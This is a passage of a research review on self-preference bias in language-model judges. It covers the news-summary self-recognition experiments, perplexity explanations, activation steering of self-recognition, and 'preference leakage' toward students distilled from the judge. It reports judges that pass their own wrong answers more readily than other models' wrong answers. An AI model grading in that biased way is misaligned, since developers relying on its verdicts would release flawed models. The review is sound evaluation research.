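Answers to mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions can be checked with an answer key or a program. Roytburg's team used the majority vote of three other models to identify wrong answers for truthfulness, translation and everyday instructions, and used GPT-5.2's judgement for news summaries. Pairs of the three voting models agreed with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent agreement, but models can agree on a wrong judgement.

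Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, quantify how much a shared tendency to err weakens a panel. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation r of 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. If a labelling panel shares the judge's mistake, it marks the wrong answer as the better one, and the case is left out of the matched comparison, which starts from answers labelled as inferior. The strong remainder of 11 points on truthfulness relies on panel labels.

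Strong judges also supply few cases because they get few questions wrong. The largest Qwen model contributed 20 wrong answers in mathematics, 45 in code and 50 in MMLU, compared with 144, 147 and 210 for the smallest Llama. The evidence is therefore most limited for the judges with the largest remaining preference. The comparison also excludes questions that only the judge got wrong, because it needs another model's wrong answer as a substitute.

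The substitutes may differ in quality from the answers they replace. Roytburg's team found that judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall, but that doesn't guarantee a fair match on any one question. Substitutes written by models related to the judge could also hide part of the bias, but the results barely changed when the team removed those substitutes.

### Newer judges and other controls

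Most of the judges in these reruns date from 2023 and 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on material with no writing style. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and then every model scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, more than a point, but nearly all the other judges rated its selections highly too.

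After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae's team found that judges gave their own selections an average advantage of 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. With them included, it was 0.18. Labels had a much larger effect, as calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. A developer who wants an impartial mark should therefore keep any hint of authorship out of the prompt.

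*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no significant favouritism. It compared judges' scores with human scores for answers by three models, then subtracted whatever judges from other families also detected in each answer. All three estimates of family preference were within 0.04 standard deviations of zero.

A study of medical answers seems to point the other way. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. The study keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

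bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This method controls for answer quality, since all the judges rank the same text, but it can't separate favouritism from disagreement about medicine. Suppose one judge treats orvexate as a daily drug and the other seven correctly treat it as weekly. That judge will rank its own daily-dose answer near the top, and the others will rank it near the bottom. The formula will then give a large bias, even though the judge would have ranked a daily-dose answer just as high whoever wrote it.

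Ansari's result and the small effects that remain in the matched comparison can both be right. Ansari's measure includes everything that makes a judge rate its own answer differently than other judges do. The matched comparison is meant to remove all of that except the effect of authorship, and it comes closest when the matched answers contain the same mistakes.

### A judge without favourites can still pass the mistake

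The matched comparison measures whether the teacher favours its own answers over another model's. Someone deciding whether to release a student model needs to know how many wrong answers will get through, and a teacher can show no favouritism while approving most of them. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer, the daily dose of orvexate, 90% of its vote whether it or an unrelated model wrote the answer. The difference is zero, so the teacher passes the test for favouritism, but it will still approve the student's daily dose nine times in ten.

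In Roytburg's results on code, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows no favouritism (a difference of −0.4 points), but it gives wrong programs about half the vote whoever wrote them, even when the alternative works. The 72-billion-parameter model has the largest difference of the eleven judges, 10.3 points, yet it gives its own wrong programs only 25.8% of the vote and other models' wrong programs 15.5%. A developer who chose a judge for its lack of favouritism would pick the smaller model and let more broken code through.

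Asking a judge to reason before it votes can reduce its self-preference but make it more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg's team did this with five judges on MMLU, the remaining self-preference fell in all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but the rate at which the model voted for other models' wrong answers rose from 42.1% to 58.5%. That rate also rose for the other four judges. The runs with reasoning included many more wrong answers, 591 against 58 for Llama 3.3, so some of the change may come from the difference in questions.

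These tests are all pairwise, but *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that saw one answer at a time. Six small vision-language models answered medical questions about scans and other pictures, then judged whether their answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Jin's team also had every model judge the others' wrong answers, without showing which model wrote each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At the low end of that range, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own. Jin and colleagues leave open whether shared blind spots, style or something else causes the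 difference.

Another of their tests suggests that blind spots matter. When they hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it was correct only 8% of the time. In about three-quarters of cases, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. It could not have been favouring an author, because it saw no earlier answer. A teacher that works out the dose of orvexate before reading the student's answer will probably arrive at "once a day" again and agree with the student.

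## Testing whether a judge recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason

In the matched comparison, three large judges still favoured their own version of an answer when both versions made the same mistake. One possible reason is that a judge can tell that it wrote the text and scores it higher because of that. Panickssery and colleagues made this claim in 2024, and much of the later work starts from their experiment.

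### The news-summary experiment

Panickssery and colleagues sampled 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. In XSUM a summary is a single sentence, and in CNN/DailyMail it is three or four short highlights. Every article came with a human-written summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each wrote summaries in the same form and then served as a judge.

The team asked every judge which summaries it had written and, in a separate prompt, which it preferred. In the pairwise format, the judge saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person and replied with the digit 1 or 2. Its score was the probability it gave to the digit for its own summary, averaged over both orders. In the individual format, the judge saw one summary and either answered yes or no to the authorship question or gave a mark from 1 to 5. To put these results on the same scale as the pairwise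 scores, the team divided the score for the judge's own summary by the sum of the two summaries' scores. A judge that gives its own summary 4 and the other summary 3 gets 4/7, or 0.57. In both formats, 0.5 means no difference.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the two other models and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance, with average scores between 0.48 and 0.54. Human summaries were the easiest for all three models to distinguish from their own, and the only ones Llama 2 could. GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference, scoring 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail.

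GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was partly deserved, since human raters in a sample of 900 comparisons chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The team argued that these modest differences in quality were too small to explain the size of GPT-4's preference. However, when Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched comparison to the experiment, the preference reversed.

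### Training a judge to recognise itself

GPT-4 scores higher than Llama 2 on both recognition and preference, but the two models differ in almost every respect, so this is little evidence that one causes the other. Panickssery's team tried to change recognition alone. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 of the articles to pick out their own summary from a pair, then tested them on the other 500.

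The team reports that both models passed 90% accuracy. The average scores bear this out for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 scored only 0.45 to 0.79 after the same training, depending on the dataset. The case for a causal link therefore rests mainly on GPT-3.5. Its pairwise scores, when it trained and took the test on the same dataset, were:

| Training task | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN/DailyMail, recognition | CNN/DailyMail, preference |
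|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Find own summary, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Find own summary, 500 articles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Find the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Find the summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Find the more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The study is best known for finding that self-preference rises linearly with self-recognition, and by almost the same amount. The effect also carried over between datasets. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/DailyMail.

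The team added the control tasks in the last three rows to check whether fine-tuning itself distorted the results. The models fine-tuned on these tasks fell on the same line as the others, which the team took as support for its hypothesis.

The control rows also allow a simpler explanation, that each trained model kept doing the task it was trained on whatever the prompt asked. Training GPT-3.5 to find the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship. Yet on CNN/DailyMail, the trained model rejected its own summaries at nearly the same rate when asked which summary it wrote as when asked which was better. It may have picked the longer summary in both cases, since the prompts share a layout and all take a single digit as the answer. If so, the model trained to find its own summary may also have kept doing that when asked for the better one. Every trained model would then fall on the line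 relating self-recognition to self-preference, whether or not recognition causes preference.

Panickssery and colleagues offer a partial answer by pointing out that a model might recognise itself by its wordiness, which would make length part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation. The individual format also helps somewhat, because a mark from 1 to 5 is a different kind of answer from the one the model trained on. In that format, self-recognition training on 500 XSUM articles raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over human ones from 0.53 to 0.75, so more than a habit of choosing a digit had carried over. But training on readability raised the same figure to 0.62, and self-recognition training raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

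### Reverse causation and swapped labels

Causation could also run the other way. A model that writes better summaries than its rivals might recognise them by their quality, in which case the correlation would involve no favouritism. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original ones. In runs where fine-tuning had not damaged the model's writing, the judges gave the new summaries a score of 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean a tie. So the training had not raised recognition by making the summaries better.

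That result does not address the possibility that an untrained judge, unable to tell who wrote a summary, names the one it prefers as its own. Its answers about authorship and preference would then agree on many pairs because preference determined both. Before any training, GPT-3.5's confidence on the two questions was positively correlated across XSUM pairs (rank correlation 0.41), which would be expected whether recognition influences preference or preference influences the authorship answer.

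In a further test, the team printed an author's name after each summary and sometimes swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summary a score of 0.73 with correct labels but 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the other author's text when that text carried GPT-4's name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's score for its own summary fell only from 0.94 to 0.89 when the labels were swapped, and Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset. A name can therefore sway a judge, but for GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail, something in the text outweighed it.

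The team wrote that its experiments give evidence for the causal claim without fully validating it, which would take tools for examining a model's internal workings. The evidence also comes from comparing whole models, where judges that are better at recognising their own writing tend to show more self-preference. It does not establish that a judge favours a particular summary because it has recognised that summary. To test this, the team suggested rewording summaries until the judge can no longer recognise them and checking whether the preference also disappears. The result would still be ambiguous, because rewording also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote the original.

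### The rival explanation: predictable text

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | text so far) )

where P is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time.

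*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* argues that judges favour their own text because they prefer low-perplexity text, and their own usually has low perplexity. Wataoka's team used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote. They measured bias as how often a judge agrees with human voters who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with those who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of 1,960 votes in its favour (94.5%) and 118 of 278 votes against it (42.5%). Its bias of 0.52 was the largest of the eight judges.

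They then tested the explanation in three steps.

1. Compute the judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, and group the pairs by the difference.
2. Within each group, compare how often the judge and the human voters choose the same side.
3. Separate the pairs that include the judge's own answer from those that don't. If authorship matters beyond predictability, the judge should be more generous in the pairs that include its own.

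Most of the judges tended to favour the more predictable answer, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges tested, it made no clear difference whether they had written the predictable answer themselves.

The six judges did not include GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, because the team could not obtain perplexities for them, so the explanation was not tested on the most biased judge. Of the six, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had a marked bias. Another, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text, yet its self-preference was slightly negative. If familiarity were enough to produce self-preference, this judge should have shown some.

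The team examined examples for GPT-4 and suggests that a strong model may judge by how closely an answer follows the policies it learned in training, such as stating its limits first. This is slightly different from judging by predictability. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 opened by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred the answer with the caveat. A student trained on GPT-4's answers would learn to open with the same caveat.

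### Comparing the two explanations on the same judges

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge wrongly accepts its own outputs, divided by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. To test familiarity, they sorted all the outputs each judge marked into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. If predictability explains the bias, the ratio should fall to 1 when the judge finds the texts about equally predictable. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by its answer.

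| Benchmark | Ratio, most predictable quarter | Ratio, own outputs it recognised | Ratio, own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, considerable bias remained among outputs of similar predictability, which suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain it. The size of the remaining bias is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.61. The outputs were also only roughly matched, because a judge's own code may still be the most predictable within the most predictable quarter. On the other two benchmarks, little or no bias remained. The three less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to test whether familiarity explains the bias.

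The gap between recognised and unrecognised outputs is much larger on code. Judges were nearly twice as lenient with their own failures as with other models' when they identified the code as theirs, and stricter than usual when they didn't. On medical answers, they were stricter than usual with their own failures when they didn't recognise them, but neither stricter nor more lenient when they did. On IFEval, the intervals for the two groups overlap.

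This is the best support for recognition at the level of single outputs, but it has the same weakness as the evidence from summaries. A judge may claim a program as its own because the code looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. Length could also contribute. Across all twelve judges in the study, the ratio on code was 0.90 for a judge's shortest outputs and 5.32 for its longest. If recognition drives the leniency, the judge should also be lenient towards another model's code that it mistakes for its own, but the split can't test this because it covers only outputs the judge wrote.

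### How well models recognise their own text

A judge can't favour text for being its own unless it can somehow recognise it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, examined that ability in one small model. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery wrote the news-summary study.) They used about 1,000 texts from each of four sources, including the two news datasets.

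When shown pairs of texts, Llama 3 8B Instruct could tell its own writing from human writing on all four sources, and from other models' writing on three. But its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a cue. When all the texts were cut to the same length, it lost most of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models, though it could still tell it from human writing. It may have been recognising a style that chat models share, probably from similar training on human feedback.

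When shown one text at a time, the assistant model recognised its own writing better than chance on three of the four sources, with accuracies of 57%, 61% and 66%. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored about 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that a model learns what its own writing looks like during that training.

The results also show that, in this model at least, recognising a text as its own is not the same as finding it predictable. The model's own text had a much lower perplexity than human text, so it could have answered well from perplexity alone, but it mostly did worse than that. Its answers barely correlated with perplexity (0.16 at most), and usually in the wrong direction.

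The team then looked for recognition inside the model:

1. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed its own text and disclaimed the human one.
2. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for both kinds of text.
3. They subtracted the average for human texts from the average for its own, which gives a direction in the space of activations.
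4. They removed the parts of that direction that merely reflected answering yes or using words such as "I".

Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text it saw, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Applying the direction only while the model read a text also changed which texts it later claimed as its own. On an unrelated task about recognising people's names, adding the direction had no effect and subtracting it had a modest one, so the direction doesn't simply make the model agree. Panickssery and colleagues had said that a causal test would need tools of this kind. The missing experiment is to add and subtract the direction while a judge marks answers, and see whether the marks change.

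Other models do much worse when asked directly whether they wrote a text. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 scored below 50%, worse than GPT-3.5. More recently, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages as if they were students, then had four commercial models label each message as human or AI. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus at most 14%. The test was hard because many of the messages imitated a particular student's style. It also asked whether an AI had written each message, not whether the judge had, but a model that labels its own message as human has not recognised it as its own.

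A model that answers wrongly may still have information that distinguishes AI text from human text. Claude Opus's confidence ratings still ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models, and these separated AI text from human text well, while the models' own answers did not. Training with correct labels could change the answers without making them reliable. After 2,000 labelled examples from news, a model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but were reversed on chat messages. Panickssery's team trained on one set of news summaries and tested on another, so their result may not extend far beyond news.

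The recognition hypothesis is hard to refute because, when a judge fails to identify its own text but still favours it, a defender can reply that the judge's activations encoded the authorship even though its answer did not. This reply is sometimes reasonable, but it needs a measurement of the activations to support it. Without one, no result could count against the hypothesis.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

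If the experimenter labels each text with its author, there is no need to measure whether the judge recognises its own writing. Chae and colleagues found that judges scoring selections of story elements showed almost no favouritism until the selections were labelled by who had made them. To test the effect of the labels, the team gave each judge 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Neither label named a model, so a famous name could not affect the score, though it might have in the news-summary experiment.

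Six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label than they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them. When the judges reviewed research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility.

Chae's team takes the results as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Each model made characteristic choices, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet it did not favour them once the analysis controlled for quality. This argument counts against a broad notion of familiarity, but it is weaker against Wataoka's version, which concerns the wording of a text, because every model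 chose from the same list of human-written story elements.

The labels show that telling a judge who wrote a text is enough to change the mark it gives, but not that a judge works out the authorship without labels. When Chae's judges had no labels, they either failed to recognise their selections or recognised them but did not favour them.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are most lenient towards what they have just produced and much less lenient towards other models' outputs.

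### What each explanation predicts for a student

Under the recognition account, a teacher favours its student's answers only when it mistakes them for its own. Models do make such mistakes. In the individual format of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4's average confidence that it was the author was 20% for Llama 2's summaries and 4% for its own. Llama 3 also had trouble telling its own answers from those of other chat models when they were of equal length, which suggests that a student trained to write like its teacher could pass for it. If the account is right, the teacher's leniency should be concentrated on the answers it claims as its own. Finding that a teacher favours its student's answers generally, without claiming them, would be evidence against the account.

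A teacher may favour its student's text because the text is familiar, without mistaking it for its own. If familiarity is the cause, the teacher will give higher scores to text it finds predictable, including text from an unrelated model that happens to write in a similar way. The advantage should grow with the text's similarity to the teacher's own writing, whether or not the teacher says it wrote the text.

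Distillation doesn't guarantee that a student's text will be familiar to its teacher, in the sense of being predictable to it. A small student can learn to give its teacher's answers a high probability and still write sentences the teacher would rarely produce. On-policy distillation targets familiarity directly, because the teacher grades the student's own text. If familiarity causes the bias, the teacher should favour students trained this way more strongly.

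Labelling an answer with an author can help to show whether a judge is lenient because it mistakes the answer for its own or because the wording is familiar. Suppose the teacher reviews the student's answer about orvexate with a note saying that another model wrote it. The note should remove the leniency if mistaken identity caused it, but not if familiarity did, because the wording is the same. Since a label can lower the mark for any text, the tester also has to attach the same note to an unrelated model's answer and compare the effects.

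Neither account has much bearing on the wrong dose itself. Suppose the teacher gives "day" a probability of 0.9 and "week" a probability of 0.05 where the answer states how often to take the drug. In a 50-token answer with everything else unchanged, correcting the dose would raise the perplexity by only about 6%, because one token's surprise is averaged over all 50. The phrasing of the other 49 tokens affects perplexity far more, so a preference for predictable text is mostly a preference for a style.

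## Testing whether a judge favours a student trained on its outputs

Developers rarely publish their models' training data, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a judge is grading a student trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Preference Leakage* by training their own student models. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced the term "preference leakage" and is still the main direct test of it.

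Leakage occurs when a judge related to a student's teacher scores the student's answers higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would, because of features such as style, format or wording that the student picked up from the teacher. The judge may be the teacher itself, a model fine-tuned or distilled from the teacher, a model from which the teacher was fine-tuned or distilled, or another model in the same family.

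### Students that differ only in their teacher

In the main experiment, the teacher is also the judge.

1. Li's team sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all of them.
3. The team fine-tuned three copies of one base model, each on a different teacher's answers. It did this with Mistral 7B and again with Qwen2.5 14B, which made six students.
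4. Students with the same base model answered the same test questions, and the teachers judged their answers in pairs. The questions came from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult ones, and AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 whose scoring method reduces the advantage of longer answers.

The team avoided the assistant versions of Mistral and Qwen because those might already have been trained on another model's outputs. The two students in a pair share a base model and a set of prompts, so any difference between them comes from their teachers or from chance.

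To measure leakage, let W(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. Let M(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), which is that student's win rate averaged over the two judges. Then

leakage score = ½ × [ (W(i, i) − M(i, j)) / M(i, j) + (W(j, j) − M(j, i)) / M(j, i) ]

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate, and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student's average win rate is then 50%. Its own judge's figure is 10 points higher, and 10/50 is 20% for both students, so the score is 20%. If the two judges agree on the win rates, the score is zero.

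With the Mistral students on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave that same student 36.8%, which results in a score of 18.4%. Each teacher rated its own student the winner, so the choice between the two students would have depended on which judge was used.

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student, in percentage points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If one judge gives its own student a 95% win rate and the other judge gives that student 85%, the gap is 10 points but the score is 28%, because the weaker student's win rate triples from 5% to 15%. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the judges reached different verdicts in many comparisons.

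### Which judges favour their students

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. These are the scores for all six pairs of teachers, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Teachers, each judging both students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
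| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The paper calls leakage widespread, which is fair for four of the six pairs, but the other two, both involving Llama, show essentially none.

A pair's score combines the behaviour of two judges, so it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each. When GPT-4o gives its student 55% and Gemini gives that student 37%, the true figure could be 46%, with both judges equally biased, or 55%, with the whole gap due to Gemini. To find out, Li's team had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

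A rough calculation gives the same order. If each judge had a fixed bias towards its own student, and a pair's score were the sum of the two judges' biases, the Mistral scores for the three original teachers would imply a bias of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Gemini's bias would then account for most of the headline 23.6%. The Claude scores don't fit this model, because Claude's bias would have to be about −8 against Gemini's student and +7 against GPT-4o's. The strength of a judge's bias towards its student probably depends on the rival's answers, so it is risky to apply one pair's score to another.

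The large scores are unlikely to be sampling noise. When the team resampled the 500 Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, the four scores involving Gemini among the original teachers were significantly above zero, and the two for GPT-4o and Llama were not. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, averaging 32.1% for a Qwen3 8B student. But the size of a score depends on how the judges' instructions are worded. When the team reworded them, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, though it fell by only two points on AlpacaEval. A difference of a few points between two conditions is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in leakage.

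### Descendants, relatives and other kinds of training

To see what affects leakage, Li's team varied the judge and the training method, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini throughout.

| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each teacher judges its own student | 23.6% |
| Each teacher judges a student of its student, trained on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Each teacher judges a student of its student, trained on new prompts | 22.3% |
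| A model from the teacher's series judges | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series judges | 2.8% |
| The student trains on the teacher's verdicts, not its answers | 5.2% |
| The student doesn't train on the teacher but sees four of its answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

For the second and third rows, a Mistral student generated a new set of answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral was trained on them. This new student was not trained on any text from the original teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, yet they favoured it almost as much as one trained directly on their outputs. A developer who trains a student on an open model's outputs may therefore end up with one that GPT-4o favours, even without using GPT-4o.

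Leakage was much lower when the judge was a different model from the teacher's family. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to differences in architecture and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and a judge that often picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, which brings the score towards zero whether or not the judge is biased. The team's definition of leakage requires judges of comparable ability, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is much weaker than GPT-4o.

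The last two rows show that most of the leakage comes from copying the teacher's text. For the 5.2% result, the team first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers. The teacher then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student trained on those choices by direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Leakage fell by more than three-quarters when the student learned from the teacher's choices instead of its text. This result doesn't establish how much leakage occurs in on-policy distillation, where the teacher's grades shape the student's style far more than a choice between two finished answers can.

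Most real students learn from a mixture of sources. To imitate this, Li's team trained students on 30,000 answers, taking 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the teacher and the rest from people or from various other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and the team found no threshold below which it clearly disappeared.

The effect of student size is less clear. The team reports that smaller students cause more leakage, and suggests this is because a small model may be able to learn only the features that recur in every answer, such as the format. In the Llama 3 family, the score falls slightly with size, from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it is 31.1% at half a billion, peaks at 35.4% at 3 billion and is 27.9% at 14 billion. These differences are smaller than the effect of rewording the instructions on Arena-Hard. But in an appendix to the same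 paper, the team writes that more powerful students tend to show greater leakage. Leakage occurs at every size tested, up to 14 billion parameters.

### Judges that can't name their students

According to the recognition account, a teacher favours its student because it mistakes the student's text for its own. If so, the teacher should have some ability to identify that text. Li's team asked each judge whether its own student had written an answer, showing first one answer at a time and then two at a time. Guessing would be right half the time.

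| Judge | One answer at a time | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Gemini, the judge with the strongest bias, did no better than chance. However, a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, could usually tell the students' answers apart. After the team trained it on 80% of the answers, it identified the correct student for 82.4% of the rest, compared with a third for random guessing among the three students. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites other evidence that students keep identifiable traces of their teachers, and warns that models may agree because they inherited the same traits rather than because they reasoned independently.

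A student's text contains clear traces of its teacher, and the teacher judges that text more favourably even though it can't identify whose student wrote it. This counts against the idea that a judge first identifies its student's text and then scores it higher, and fits the idea that a judge favours a style it would have used itself. A developer therefore can't detect leakage by asking the judge whether its student wrote the text.

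The comparison between judge and classifier is not quite fair, since the classifier learned from labelled examples and the judges had none. Li's prompt also asked whether the author was a model trained on data the judge had produced, and a judge has no obvious way of knowing that such a model exists. A judge that identified the text as its own might well have answered no. Llama scored 29.8%, though a judge with no information should score about 50%. If Llama consistently chose the other teacher's student, it could distinguish the two students but mislabelled them. None of this supports the recognition account, but a better test would ask the teacher whether it wrote the answer itself.

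### Removing the teacher's style

Li and colleagues tested how much leakage depends on surface features by having a small model, Qwen3 8B, remove either the style (tone and sentence rhythm), the format or the wording while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
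| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing the style cut leakage by about half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. The team concludes that judges respond mainly to style and format and that wording matters little. That is true of the Llama and Gemini pair, but for GPT-4o and Gemini, changing only the wording reduced leakage by 6.3 points, compared with 8.5 for removing the style. Some of the reduction may therefore come from passing both answers through the same rewriter, which makes them sound more alike regardless of which feature it is supposed to remove. Testing a rewrite that deliberately preserved all three features would show how much of the reduction comes from the rewriter.

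At least 9% remained in every version for these two pairs. Removing all three features together might have lowered the score further, but Li's team removed only one at a time. The remaining bias could also come from an answer's content rather than its style, such as which points it includes or which dose it recommends. When the team compared remedies against human labels, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias.

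### A disagreement between judges is not an error

The leakage score measures how much two judges disagree about the same pair of students, without using correct labels, and they can disagree for several reasons. GPT-4o may favour thorough answers and Gemini brief ones, and their students may have learned to write accordingly. Each judge would then favour its own student for a defensible reason, but the score would be just as high as if both were rewarding mannerisms that don't improve the answers.

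A judge's factual errors can also affect the leakage score. If GPT-4o treated orvexate as a daily drug and Gemini correctly treated it as weekly, each would prefer the dose its own student had learned, and the pair would score high without any favouritism. If both judges treated it as daily and only Gemini's student, by luck, answered "once a week", both would choose GPT-4o's student. The score would be zero even though both judges had rejected the correct answer, so a low leakage score is no evidence that either judge can spot a wrong answer.

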